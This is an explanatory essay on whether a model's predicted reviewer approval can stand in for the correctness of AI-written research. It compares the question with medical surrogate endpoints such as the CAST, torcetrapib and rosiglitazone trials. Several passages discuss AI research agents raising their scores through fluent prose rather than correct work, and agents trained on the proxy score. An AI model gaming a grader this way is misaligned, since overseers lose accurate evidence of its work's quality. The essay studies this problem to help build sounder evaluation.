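# When predicted evaluator approval is a valid stand-in for research correctness

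## What predicted approval is and why it is used in place of checking

Predicted approval is a model's estimate of how a human evaluator would judge a piece of research, given as a score or as a verdict of accept or reject. Developers use it because AI systems now write research papers faster than people can check them. A model can produce the estimate in seconds and at little expense, and it agrees to some degree with reviewers' judgements. Whether it also tracks the correctness of the research is a separate question and much harder to measure.

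A developer's research agent (an AI system that carries out research tasks and writes up the results) might produce 1,000 reports a week, of which staff can properly check only 20. A proper check means reading the code, rerunning the experiments and asking whether the results support the conclusions. So a model scores the other 980, and the developer starts to rely on the scores to choose which reports anyone reads, to decide whether this month's version of the agent is better than last month's, and perhaps to train the next version.

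Those numbers are invented, but the situation is real. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FARS*, describe an automated system that wrote 166 complete machine-learning papers in its first public deployment. They recruited volunteer reviewers, who returned 282 reviews in about three weeks, covering 140 of the papers and leaving 26 unreviewed. Reviewing a paper takes much less work than rerunning its experiments.

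### Three quantities and two links

Correctness means that the research's claims are true and its evidence supports them, whatever any evaluator thinks. Evaluator approval is the judgement a human reviewer gives. Predicted approval is a model's estimate of that judgement. A high score is evidence of correctness only if the model predicts the reviewer's judgement accurately and that judgement is right, and either condition can fail while the other holds.

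Even when reviewers are good, a model may predict their verdicts badly. *MLReplicate* (2026), a benchmark of AI research systems, reports a similar case. An automated pipeline of three reviewer models, built for a conference on AI scientists, judged 37 papers by these systems and accepted 10. Human experts then read the 10 and were markedly more critical. This doesn't prove the humans were right, but the pipeline's verdicts predicted theirs poorly.

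A model that predicts reviewers perfectly will reproduce their mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which 19th-century physicists believed light travelled. A model fitted to the reviewers of 1880 would have correctly forecast their approval of an aether paper, even though the aether does not exist. Similarly, a reviewer who never opens the code will approve a well-written paper with a bug in it, and a model that has learnt that reviewer's habits will predict the approval.

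Two decent links don't guarantee a decent chain, either. Say the scores correlate with reviewers' ratings at 0.7, and the ratings correlate with correctness at 0.7. The correlation $r$ between scores and correctness then has to satisfy

$$0.7 \times 0.7 - \sqrt{(1-0.7^2)(1-0.7^2)} \;\le\; r \;\le\; 0.7 \times 0.7 + \sqrt{(1-0.7^2)(1-0.7^2)}$$

which works out as anything from −0.02 to 1. The bottom of that range is what happens when the model has picked up the part of reviewers' taste that has nothing to do with correctness, such as a liking for fluent prose.

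The part of evaluators' taste that responds to surface form can be large. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built predictors that read only the surface form of a text. These reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a collection of choices between chatbot answers. Chatbot answers aren't research papers, but *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) points to a similar problem in automated reviewing, where rhetorical rewriting changes a paper's score without changing its reported content. It calls the resulting distance a quality–score gap.

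It is easy to validate a scoring model without testing whether its scores predict human approval or whether that approval indicates correctness. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) had three language models score 75 AI-written papers, found that the scores from Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.907, and took this as validating the reliability of automated evaluation. The scores may be reliable in the sense that a paper gets much the same score from either model, but as Chen and colleagues point out, an instrument can be reliable without being valid. The correlation involves no human reviewer and no check of any claim, and two models with similar training could agree because they share the same biases.

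### How a model comes to predict approval

The most common recipe starts from pairs. An evaluator sees two outputs for the same task and picks one. Developers then train a reward model, a network that reads a task $x$ and an output $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$, to give the evaluator's pick the higher number. The usual training objective, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains at textbook length, is the Bradley-Terry loss:

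$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the output the evaluator preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is the function that turns any number into a probability. The assumption is that the gap between two scores determines the chance that the evaluator prefers one output to the other. If the scores are equal, the predicted chance of the evaluator's actual choice is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred output scores 2 points higher, the chance is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the chance is 12% and the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss across all the pairs.

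The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the loss, so no score marks a report as correct, and 1,000 reports that were all wrong would still be ranked from best to worst. Whether a report is correct affects training only through the evaluator's choices. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen et al., 2025) describes an alternative, outcome reward models, which learn from answers labeled right or wrong and estimate the probability that a new answer is right. Training one requires an answer key, which new research doesn't have.

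It also matters whose choices the model learnt from, because predicted approval is always the approval of particular evaluators. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two PhD researchers rate the same 2,000 research ideas and trained a separate reward model on each researcher's ratings. The two models put pairs of ideas in the same order as their own raters about 77% and 80% of the time. The researchers were fairly alike, and each one's model matched the other's order about 75% of the time. Reward models trained on ratings from language models matched the same two people between 46% and 67% of the time, and the bottom of that range is below the 50% expected by chance.

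Collecting fresh judgements is slow, so some developers fit a model to existing ones. Conference review scores are the obvious source, and citations are another. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) matched 720,341 pairs of papers by field and date, then trained a judge model to pick the more cited paper in each pair from titles and abstracts alone. Their 30-billion-parameter version is right 83% of the time. The evaluator here is a whole research community, whose members cite papers for many different reasons.

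The cheapest way to predict approval is to give an off-the-shelf language model a conference's reviewing guidelines and ask for a review, without training it further. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, did this for The AI Scientist, a system that goes from idea to finished manuscript. Their AI reviewer writes five reviews, then acts as area chair to turn them into a decision. They compared its decisions with those of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, which they called "ground truth". Balanced accuracy, the average of the reviewer's accuracy on accepted papers and its accuracy on rejected ones, was 69% for papers up to 2024 and 66% for papers from 2025, which the model couldn't have seen in training. It accepted 52% of the 2025 papers that ICLR had rejected. Yamada and colleagues then used this reviewer to compare versions of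 The AI Scientist, and concluded that better underlying models produce better papers. The comparison with ICLR measures how well the reviewer predicts the conference's decisions, but doesn't establish that those decisions reflect the quality of the papers.

Developers can put the scorer to any of these uses, however they build it. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that reward models, which grade outputs for training, and evaluation metrics do the same job under different names. It also finds that the two research fields rarely cite each other.

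### AlphaResearch's reward model

*AlphaResearch* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that uses one such scorer. The agent searches for better algorithms on open mathematical problems, such as packing circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. It proposes an idea, writes a program and runs it. Running programs takes time, so a reward model scores each idea first and the agent drops the ones that score badly.

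Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on 24,445 ICLR peer-review records from 2017 to 2024 to predict a paper's average reviewer rating from its abstract. They set a threshold of 5.5, midway between the conference's scores for rejection and acceptance. On 100 records from ICLR 2025, the model placed 72% of papers on the correct side of the threshold, compared with 65% for human annotators with reviewing experience, 53% for GPT-5, and 37% for the same model before fine-tuning.

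A prediction counted as right if it fell on the same side of the line as the ICLR reviewers' average. The 72% therefore measures agreement with reviewers, and the test did not check whether any of the 100 papers was correct. An abstract would hardly allow such a check, since it contains the claims and almost none of the evidence. With only 100 papers, the 95% confidence interval for agreement runs from about 63% to 81%, which includes the human score. The comparison also includes a coin toss but not a rule that rejects every paper, which was right 56% of the time on Yamada and colleagues' sample of 2025 papers.

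Yu and colleagues also make a rarer comparison, between the model's verdicts and what happened when the programs ran. In the first 400 rounds on circle packing, the model rejected 151 ideas, of which 108 failed on execution and 43 worked. They count the 108 as correct rejections, which gives an accuracy of 71.5%, and note that this is close to the 72% on conference papers.

The match is probably a coincidence, since most ideas for this problem fail. The reported success rate was 28.9% among ideas the model approved, compared with 43 out of 151, or 28.5%, among those it rejected. The two figures may cover different stretches of the search, but if they are comparable, the model's approval carried almost no information about whether an idea would run. Rejecting ideas at random would also have been right about 71% of the time. The result is more worrying because running without failure is a much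 lower bar than correctness. In their appendix, Yu and colleagues concede a "fundamental mismatch" between review scores and the real usefulness of an idea.

### The vocabulary of surrogates

Medical researchers have worked on a very similar problem for decades. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that a trial uses in place of the outcome that matters, called the true outcome. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) gives blood pressure as the accepted example. Patients can't feel any effect from lowering it, but trials had amply shown that lowering it cuts the risk of heart attack and stroke, so the makers of a new blood-pressure drug need only show that pressure falls. A surrogate can usually be measured sooner and at lower cost than the true outcome, advantages that the developer with 1,000 reports would recognise.

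| Term | In medicine | In the research case |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | A new blood-pressure drug | A change to the research agent, such as a new prompt or another round of training |
| Surrogate endpoint | Blood pressure | Predicted approval |
| True outcome | Heart attack and stroke | Correctness |

Blood pressure is too favourable a comparison, though, because predicted approval stands in for evaluators' actual approval, which itself stands in for correctness. Prostate-specific antigen, a protein that doctors measure in the blood, is a closer comparison. By 1993 doctors knew that it tracked the volume of a prostate tumour, which is obviously relevant to survival. Ellenberg still thought it unclear whether the protein could replace survival studies. She wanted data showing that the patients whose levels fell most under treatment lived longer, and that this held across different treatments.

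She had reason to be cautious, because some drugs had improved a surrogate but shortened lives. She also warned that a surrogate suited to one class of treatments may be misleading for another class that works by a different mechanism. The same worry applies to research agents. One change might make an agent rerun its experiments before writing up, while another might teach it to write smoother abstracts, and both could raise predicted approval by the same amount. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies the medical framework to AI evaluation, treating each change to a system as a trial. It counts agreement with human judges as only one of four kinds of validity.

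### Tasks with a clear check, and fuzzy tasks

Some research can be checked directly and needs no surrogate. When AlphaResearch packs 32 circles into a square, a short program confirms that they fit and adds up the radii. The total was 2.939, against 2.936 for the best human result, and a reviewer's opinion of the idea behind the packing doesn't change it. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute call such tasks crisp. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, has no clear criteria of success, and competent experts may disagree about it.

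A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. People easily recognize a picture of a bus, even though it is hard to specify what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about a narrower class, the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so that approval need not indicate correctness. Adding reviewers helps little on these tasks, because averaging their judgements removes the errors that differ between people but leaves the ones they share.

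Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, study an easier version of the developer's problem, in which experts are assumed to judge the work well but have time to judge only a few outputs, and a proxy reward model scores the rest. One of their two test tasks is to plan a first experiment for a proposal in AI alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. In the experiments a stronger language model plays the expert, so the results bear on how well a weak grader can match a strong one, but not on whether the plans were good.

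In most real reports, a developer can check whether the code runs and whether the numbers in a table match the logs, but the conclusion the agent draws from them is a matter of judgement. Even work that looks clear-cut involves judgement. Bowkis and colleagues, for example, mention automated red teaming, the search for bad behaviour in a model, where somebody has to choose which behaviours to look for. A single score for the whole report combines the parts that can be checked with the parts that need judgement. A developer would do better to check directly what can be checked and use predicted approval only for the rest.

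Whether predicted approval is valid depends on how it is used, which outputs are scored and how the agent has changed. The developer needs to know in which of these cases a higher score means more correct research. Staff might be able to use the scores to choose which 20 reports to open first, even if the scores are useless for deciding whether the new version of the agent makes fewer mistakes than the old one.

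## Medical treatments that improved a measurement and harmed patients

Doctors have often prescribed a drug because it improved a laboratory measurement, and some of those drugs turned out to kill people. Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves a surrogate, a measurement used in place of the outcome, but worsens the outcome itself, even though the surrogate is associated with better outcomes. This happened with the heart drugs encainide and flecainide, the cholesterol drug torcetrapib and, less clearly, the diabetes drug rosiglitazone.

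### Encainide and flecainide

After a heart attack many people have extra heartbeats, in which the heart's main pumping chamber contracts before it has had time to fill. Cardiologists knew that patients with disturbed rhythms died sooner, and they had a plausible explanation, which Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, quotes from the philosopher Jeremy Howick. The attack damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, the damage produces extra beats, and extra beats can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, an electrical chaos that soon kills unless someone shocks the heart. Large population studies had linked 25% to 50% of sudden cardiac deaths to arrhythmias. Encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so doctors expected them to prevent deaths. They came to give drugs of this class to hundreds of thousands of patients a year,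 according to DeMets, Psaty and Fleming (2020), in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded a proper test, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in June 1987 at 27 clinical centres. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a registry entry, reports that patients first took the drugs openly and that the investigators randomised only those who responded. The surrogate had therefore already improved in everyone who was randomised. Of these 1,727 patients, 1,455 were assigned to encainide, flecainide or a placebo, and the other 272 to moricizine or a placebo.

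In April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the interim data and was surprised to find that 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs. The final count covers 1,498 patients over an average of ten months.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
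| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

In the treated group 8.3% of patients died, against 3.5% in the comparison group, or roughly one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Only the deaths revealed the harm, because fainting, heart failure, further heart attacks and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were about equally common in both groups. A doctor with a handful of such patients would have seen the extra beats disappear, and would have had little reason to blame the drug when a patient died, because some heart patients die without taking it.

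The investigators couldn't say why the drugs had increased deaths, but one clue was that the danger depended on the kind of heart attack the patient had had. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* reports a risk of death on the drugs, relative to placebo, of 8.7 after a non-Q-wave attack and 1.7 after a Q-wave attack (the names refer to a sign on the heart tracing). It cites this difference as evidence that the drugs interact with ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, rather than with old scars.

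Experiments on dogs support this. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* reports that in dogs with acute ischaemia, flecainide provoked dangerous rhythms, usually fibrillation, at the concentrations doctors aim for in patients. It took about 20 times as much to provoke them in dogs whose heart attacks had healed. So the drug probably steadied the heartbeat ordinarily but made fibrillation more likely the next time part of the heart ran short of blood.

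Philosophers still disagree about the lesson of CAST. Howick argues that it shows how badly mechanistic reasoning can fail when doctors poorly understand a complicated mechanism, and why they should prefer statistical evidence from randomised trials. Bennett Holman replies that this leaves out how the profession came to rely on the mechanism. Experts had disagreed about the mechanism, and even Bernard Lown, a prominent supporter of the idea that extra beats bring on sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment for them.

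The drug companies and the FDA, the US drug regulator, then held a conference to decide whether trials had to count deaths or could count extra beats instead. Joel Morganroth, the cardiologist who led the panel, had company support. Most of the speakers favoured the industry's position, and by Holman's account Morganroth headed off critical discussion several times. The FDA accepted extra beats as a substitute for deaths, although several of its members acknowledged that suppressing them didn't guarantee a benefit. The companies then ran a marketing campaign in which the same study appeared in several journals. Leefmann calls the result manufactured certainty, assuming for the sake of argument that Holman's version is correct.

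The two readings are more compatible than the dispute suggests. The sponsors' influence explains why the FDA accepted a contested surrogate, but the drugs would have been just as deadly if a disinterested committee had chosen that surrogate. Howick's lesson needs correcting because the case for the surrogate also rested on statistical evidence from population studies linking arrhythmias to death. Nobody had a randomised trial that counted deaths. Holman's history is still a useful warning for AI developers, who often choose the scoring model for their own agents and have a stake in the result.

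### Torcetrapib

Pfizer had a commercial interest in torcetrapib but still ran the trial that ended the drug's development. Torcetrapib blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. Blocking it raises HDL ("good") cholesterol and lowers LDL ("bad") cholesterol. Brody, Sitlani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data* that both changes are associated with lower rates of heart disease. Pfizer hoped the drug would prevent heart disease.

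The ILLUMINATE trial enrolled 15,067 people aged 45 to 75 with a history of cardiovascular disease or with type 2 diabetes. All took atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol-lowering drug, and about half also took torcetrapib. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking torcetrapib. After a year on the drug, patients' HDL was up by 72.1% and their LDL was down by 24.9%, both large improvements in the surrogate measures.

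It also raised the rate of major cardiovascular events by 25% (95% confidence interval 9% to 44%) and the rate of death from any cause by 58% (14% to 119%). Pfizer had planned to follow patients for an average of 4.5 years but stopped the trial after a median follow-up of 550 days, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors. The harm took a while to show even though the trial was large and counted deaths directly. Only a month before the trial ended, the safety board had told Pfizer there was no reason to stop it, according to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007).

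Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mmHg, which was the obvious explanation for the harm. But the patients whose pressure rose most had lower mortality than those whose pressure rose less, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010). The investigators also considered aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt and lose potassium. Aldosterone levels rose on the drug, and patients whose potassium fell by more than the median had a higher risk of death. The investigators made these comparisons after the fact, between patients who may have differed in other ways, so neither comparison establishes what caused the harm.

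Brody and colleagues looked again at why torcetrapib harmed patients, using blood samples from the trial, in which 200 proteins had changed after three months on the drug. They set aside the proteins that cholesterol itself affects and had usable genetic data for 95 of the rest. Because people inherit slightly different levels of these proteins, the team could use the genetic data to estimate each protein's effect on health. Seventeen of the 95 appeared to affect at least one health outcome, and four of those would have raised blood pressure, as happened in the trial. These proteins may help explain the harm, but its cause remains unsettled nineteen years after Pfizer stopped the trial.

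### Rosiglitazone

People with type 2 diabetes have too much sugar in their blood and a high risk of heart disease. Doctors track blood sugar with HbA1c, the share of a patient's haemoglobin that has sugar attached to it, which reflects the average level over the past few months. Rosiglitazone lowered HbA1c in short trials, and on that basis American regulators approved the drug in 1999 and European regulators in 2000 (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, 2022, *Surrogate endpoints in trials*). It was reasonable to expect that better sugar control would eventually spare patients some of the complications of diabetes.

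The RECORD trial tested this by adding rosiglitazone to patients' standard drugs. Its investigators followed 4,447 people with type 2 diabetes for six years and counted hospital stays and deaths from cardiovascular causes. Rosiglitazone didn't reduce them, and more of the patients taking it went into hospital with heart failure. Pooled analyses of other trials also suggested more heart attacks. Ciani and colleagues call that increase only potential, while Schievink, Lambers Heerspink and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Surrogate Endpoints in Regulating Medicines for Cardio-Renal Disease*, state it as fact. The cautious wording seems safer, so this case is weaker than the other two. The harm is clear for heart failure, but RECORD had nothing like the excess of deaths in CAST.

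Rosiglitazone causes heart failure by making the body retain fluid, which strains the heart. Blood sugar tests don't detect this fluid retention. Europe withdrew the drug in 2010. By then, concerns about rosiglitazone had already led the FDA to require makers of new drugs that lower HbA1c to rule out cardiovascular harm.

Fluoride made the spines of women with osteoporosis considerably denser but did not prevent spinal fractures, and the women broke other bones more often.

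### Why a better measurement can go with a worse outcome

Two biostatisticians, Thomas Fleming and David DeMets, sorted such failures by cause in a 1996 paper, *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*. The surrogate may not lie on the causal path from the disease to the outcome. The disease may harm patients along several paths, while the treatment acts only on the one that runs through the surrogate. Or the treatment may have effects that bypass the surrogate.

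A simple equation helps to tell these apart. If positive numbers mean improvement, then

$$\Delta_T = \beta\,\Delta_S + \delta$$

Here $\Delta_S$ is how much the treatment improves the surrogate, and $\beta$ is how much the true outcome improves for each unit of improvement in the surrogate itself. Anything the treatment does by other routes goes into $\delta$, and $\Delta_T$ is the net effect on the true outcome. (Real effects needn't add up this neatly.)

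If the surrogate isn't on the causal path, $\beta$ is zero. If it is on one of several paths, $\beta$ is positive but may be smaller than data from untreated patients suggest, because patients with bad readings are often badly off along the other paths too. In both cases, the worst outcome from the surrogate's contribution alone is no benefit. The treatment does harm only if $\delta$ is negative and larger in magnitude than that contribution.

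The excess deaths in CAST must have come from an effect of the drugs other than suppressing extra beats, and fibrillation during ischaemia fits. CAST doesn't show whether suppressing extra beats does any good by itself. Suppression might have saved a few lives while the drugs' other effect killed more patients.

Torcetrapib's harm was also a bypass, but here a second CETP inhibitor, evacetrapib, helps to separate the terms. Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues report in *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease* that evacetrapib improved patients' cholesterol readings but didn't reduce cardiovascular events, which occurred in 12.9% of patients on the drug and 12.8% of those on placebo. The simplest interpretation is that HDL isn't on the causal path, so raising it does no good, and that the deaths in ILLUMINATE came from something peculiar to torcetrapib. Brody and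 colleagues also think the harm probably doesn't extend to the whole class. This interpretation is incomplete, because torcetrapib also lowered LDL, which should have helped.

Rosiglitazone lowered blood sugar but did not prevent heart disease. This is consistent with diabetes harming patients through several paths, since high blood sugar is only one of the things that damage the heart and arteries, and a drug can lower it without affecting the others. Rosiglitazone also caused heart failure through a path that did not involve blood sugar.

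A treatment can also help patients without changing the measurement. Ellenberg describes a trial of interferon gamma in chronic granulomatous disease, an immune disorder. The drug protected patients very effectively against serious bacterial infections, but the laboratory markers that were supposed to explain its benefit didn't change. Researchers relying on those markers would have rejected a good drug. Similarly, a change that makes a research agent rerun its analyses without mentioning it could be rejected if the reports become more accurate but look the same to a reviewer.

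Predicted approval is a worse surrogate than most medical ones because approval isn't on any causal path to correctness. High blood pressure damages arteries, so a drug that lowers it removes a cause of harm, but a reviewer's good opinion of a finished paper doesn't make its claims truer. In the equation, $\beta$ is therefore zero, and the effect on correctness depends entirely on $\delta$, which is what the change does to the research by other routes.

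The score can still be useful. A thermometer isn't on the causal path either, but a falling temperature is good news if an antibiotic brought it down. Similarly, a rise in approval is evidence of correctness if more careful research produced it, but not if smoother prose did. The developer therefore has to know something about how the change works or check correctness separately.

### Larger effects in trials with surrogates

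Disasters are memorable, so a list of them is weak evidence of how misleading surrogates are in general. In *Comparison of treatment effect sizes*, Ciani, Buyse and colleagues (2013) collected randomised trials published in six leading medical journals in 2005 and 2006, and compared those whose primary outcome was a surrogate with those whose primary outcome mattered directly to patients. Two reviewers selected the trials and checked the data independently.

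The researchers divided the typical odds ratio in trials with surrogates by the typical odds ratio in trials with patient outcomes. An odds ratio is the factor by which a treatment improves the odds of a good result. After adjustment for the trials' characteristics, the result was 1.46. If the typical treatment in a trial with patient outcomes improved the odds by a factor of 1.2, the typical treatment in a trial with surrogates would improve them by a factor of about 1.75. Differences in the trials' risk of bias didn't explain the gap.

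In their 2022 article, Ciani and colleagues describe this as surrogates overestimating health benefits by more than 40%, a stronger claim than the design supports. The two groups of trials tested different treatments for different diseases. A drug may change a blood test a lot and survival only a little without either trial being wrong, since the blood test is usually easier to change. Companies may also use surrogates more often for drugs that produce large early effects. The confidence interval runs from 1.05 to 2.04, so the true gap could be very small or more than twice as large as reported.

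It is hard to compare a drug's effect on a surrogate with its effect on patient outcomes under the same conditions. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials* tried to do this by matching trials that won drugs FDA approval on a surrogate with later trials of the same drugs that measured patient outcomes. It also found larger effects in the earlier trials, but it had only three later trials, and it notes that these were unlikely to test exactly the same treatment against the same alternative. The gap may be smaller within a single disease. Across 101 trials of drugs for advanced colorectal cancer, effects on surrogates were on average 13% larger than effects on survival, measured as hazard ratios.

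In these medical cases, the measurements consistently overstated the benefit to patients. A developer who sees a large jump in predicted approval should likewise expect a smaller gain in correctness, if any, but can't use the medical figures to convert one into the other.

### Surrogates that have earned trust

Blood pressure has the best record as a surrogate. Ellenberg cites an overview of randomised drug trials and two further trials in older patients. Researchers in these trials lowered patients' blood pressure and also counted strokes and heart attacks. Nobody had run comparable trials for extra heartbeats before CAST. Drugs that lower pressure by quite different mechanisms have prevented strokes and heart attacks. These drugs are unlikely to all share some other helpful effect, so the pressure itself probably causes the damage.

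Schievink and colleagues mention that aliskiren lowered blood pressure but increased the risk of stroke in the ALTITUDE trial. They also surveyed 74 people from regulators, companies and universities about four measurements used as surrogates in heart and kidney disease. Respondents rated only blood pressure, as a surrogate for cardiovascular outcomes, as at least moderately accurate, with an average of 3.6 out of 5. HbA1c averaged 2.6 for the same outcomes. Respondents from industry gave blood pressure 4.1 and regulators gave it 3.3, though a gap that size could be chance in so small a survey. These ratings are themselves a form of evaluator approval, and the trials are much better evidence.

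HIV allows a cleaner comparison because doctors have tried two surrogates for it. The first was the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. A low count predicts a poor outcome. In a large placebo-controlled trial in people who had no symptoms yet, the drug zidovudine affected the count but not how fast they became ill or how many died. Ellenberg, writing the year the result came out, thought it cast more doubt on the CD4 count as a surrogate.

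Viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, has been a more reliable surrogate. Ayupova, Solovyeva and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*, give it as their example of a surrogate with predictive value. When treatment reduces viral load, the disease reliably progresses more slowly and fewer patients develop AIDS. The virus causes the disease, and antiretroviral drugs work by stopping it from multiplying, so a drug that keeps viral load low would be unlikely to leave the disease unaffected, although it could still harm the patient in some other way.

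Neither success came from a correlation alone. DeMets and colleagues write that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". They want an understanding of how the disease and the treatment work, including the treatment's unintended effects. They also want pooled results from completed trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, because that understanding is always imperfect. There is currently a good deal of evidence that predicted approval agrees with something that ought to be related to the outcome, which is the kind of evidence that extra heartbeats had before 1987. There is very little of the kind that blood pressure has.

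### Validity for one class of treatments

LDL cholesterol is a respected surrogate, but in the ILLUMINATE trial it improved while deaths increased. Blood pressure is the most respected surrogate of all, yet aliskiren lowered it in a trial where the risk of stroke went up. It therefore makes little sense to call a surrogate valid without saying what it is valid for. *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research* asks anyone proposing a surrogate to name the clinical outcome, the class of treatment and the patient population. DeMets and colleagues warn that a surrogate valid for one drug may not be valid even for another in the same class.

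Doctors couldn't assume that what they had learnt about tumour shrinkage as a stand-in for survival under chemotherapy also held for checkpoint inhibitors, a newer class of cancer drug. Chemotherapy kills tumour cells directly, while checkpoint inhibitors release the immune system to attack them. Patients whose tumours shrink live longer than those whose tumours don't, but across 24 trials of checkpoint inhibitors, the correlation between a drug's effect on shrinkage and its effect on survival was a modest 0.57, with a confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.89. DeMets and colleagues think that short-term measurements miss much of what these drugs do later on.

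Evidence of harm in one group of patients doesn't automatically apply to others either. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors have applied CAST's results well beyond the patients it tested, who had all had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. Guidelines later warned against drugs of this type in many other heart conditions, and *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* (2025) points out that there was no relevant data for some of them. Caution was reasonable after so many deaths. But if the danger comes from ischaemia, as the later evidence suggests, a patient whose heart has a good blood supply may face a much smaller risk.

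For a research agent, the counterpart of a drug class is a set of changes that act in a similar way. If a developer tries ten new prompts, checks the resulting reports properly, and finds that the prompts that raised predicted approval also reduced errors, that is good evidence about similar prompts on similar research. It is much weaker evidence about switching to a different underlying model, and weaker still about training the agent to score well, because that training targets the score and affects the research only incidentally.

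## Choosing the outcome and the changes to test

A surrogate can work for one class of treatments and fail for another, so medical researchers now have a checklist of what to explain before starting any trial whose main outcome is a surrogate. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) set it out in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*. Under it, researchers should give the evidence for the surrogate in that setting, consider whether the trial could miss harms, and explain how they will later verify the result on the outcome the surrogate stands in for.

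A developer who wants to validate predicted approval should write down the same things, and also decide what "correct" means and what the score will be used for. Doctors can nearly always agree on whether a patient has died, but "correct" can mean several things for a research paper, and the developer may want to use the score for several different jobs. Both decisions should be made before collecting any data, because anyone who has already seen the scores will be tempted to pick the definition and the job that make the scores look good.

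### What the score is for

The earliest use of predicted approval is to rank ideas before anyone runs an experiment, as AlphaResearch does. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) describes a predictor of reviewers' novelty grades for ideas. A novel idea can still fail, so the only real test of such a ranking is to carry out the ideas.

A developer can use the score to filter finished reports, choosing which ones staff should open. This requires only that higher-scoring reports from the same agent are more often correct. A score that meets this requirement may still rank two agents wrongly. Suppose half of an agent's reports are correct, and the correct ones score 6 and the incorrect ones 4. A new version gets only 40% right, but it writes so well that its correct reports score 8 and its incorrect ones 6. Within either version, the score separates correct reports from incorrect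 ones perfectly. But the average score rises from 5 to 6.8, so a developer who compared averages would adopt the worse version.

Using the score as a training reward is riskier still, because the agent changes in response to it. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) trained a research agent called Faraday using a model that grades attempts to replicate papers, after finding that the model agreed with human assessments. That agreement is evidence that the grades are accurate for the attempts people assessed, but training may lead the agent to produce quite different attempts, which the model could grade less accurately.

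*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) makes a similar jump, though its test of ideas is unusually good. Expert researchers implemented 35 unpublished ideas, spending an average of 103.4 hours on each, which yielded 33 pairs of an idea and its baseline. The prediction system picked the better one 63.6% of the time, and the paper suggests using the system as a reward model to train an idea generator. With only 33 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 78%, so the system may be no better than chance. Even if its true accuracy were 63.6%, that figure would apply only to ideas like those 35, and a generator trained on the reward would soon produce different ones.

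### Four levels of validity

Schultzberg distinguishes four claims people make when they call an evaluation valid. The examples come from software products, but the claims also apply to research if correctness replaces the product's success with users.

| Level | The claim, for research reports | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Among one agent's reports, those with higher scores are more often correct | Scores and correctness checks for a sample of reports |
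| System | Agents built on different models come in the same order by average score as by share of correct reports | Scores and checks for reports from several agents |
| Unit | When a developer compares two versions of an agent, reports with the same score are equally likely to be correct, whichever version wrote them | Scores and checks for reports from both versions |
| Trial | Changes that raise the score more also raise the share of correct reports more | The effect on both, for many changes |

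At the output level, a developer who replaces the usual human verdicts with proper checks has enough evidence to justify filtering.

The unit-level claim is the Prentice criterion, named after the statistician Ross Prentice. It holds if, once you know the surrogate, also knowing the treatment doesn't help you predict the true outcome. The fluent agent above fails it because a report that scores 6 is correct if the old version wrote it and incorrect if the new version did. Schultzberg thinks that product teams ordinarily can't test this claim, because they score a system's outputs but measure success on its users. Testing it is easier in research, because a single report can have both a score and a correctness check.

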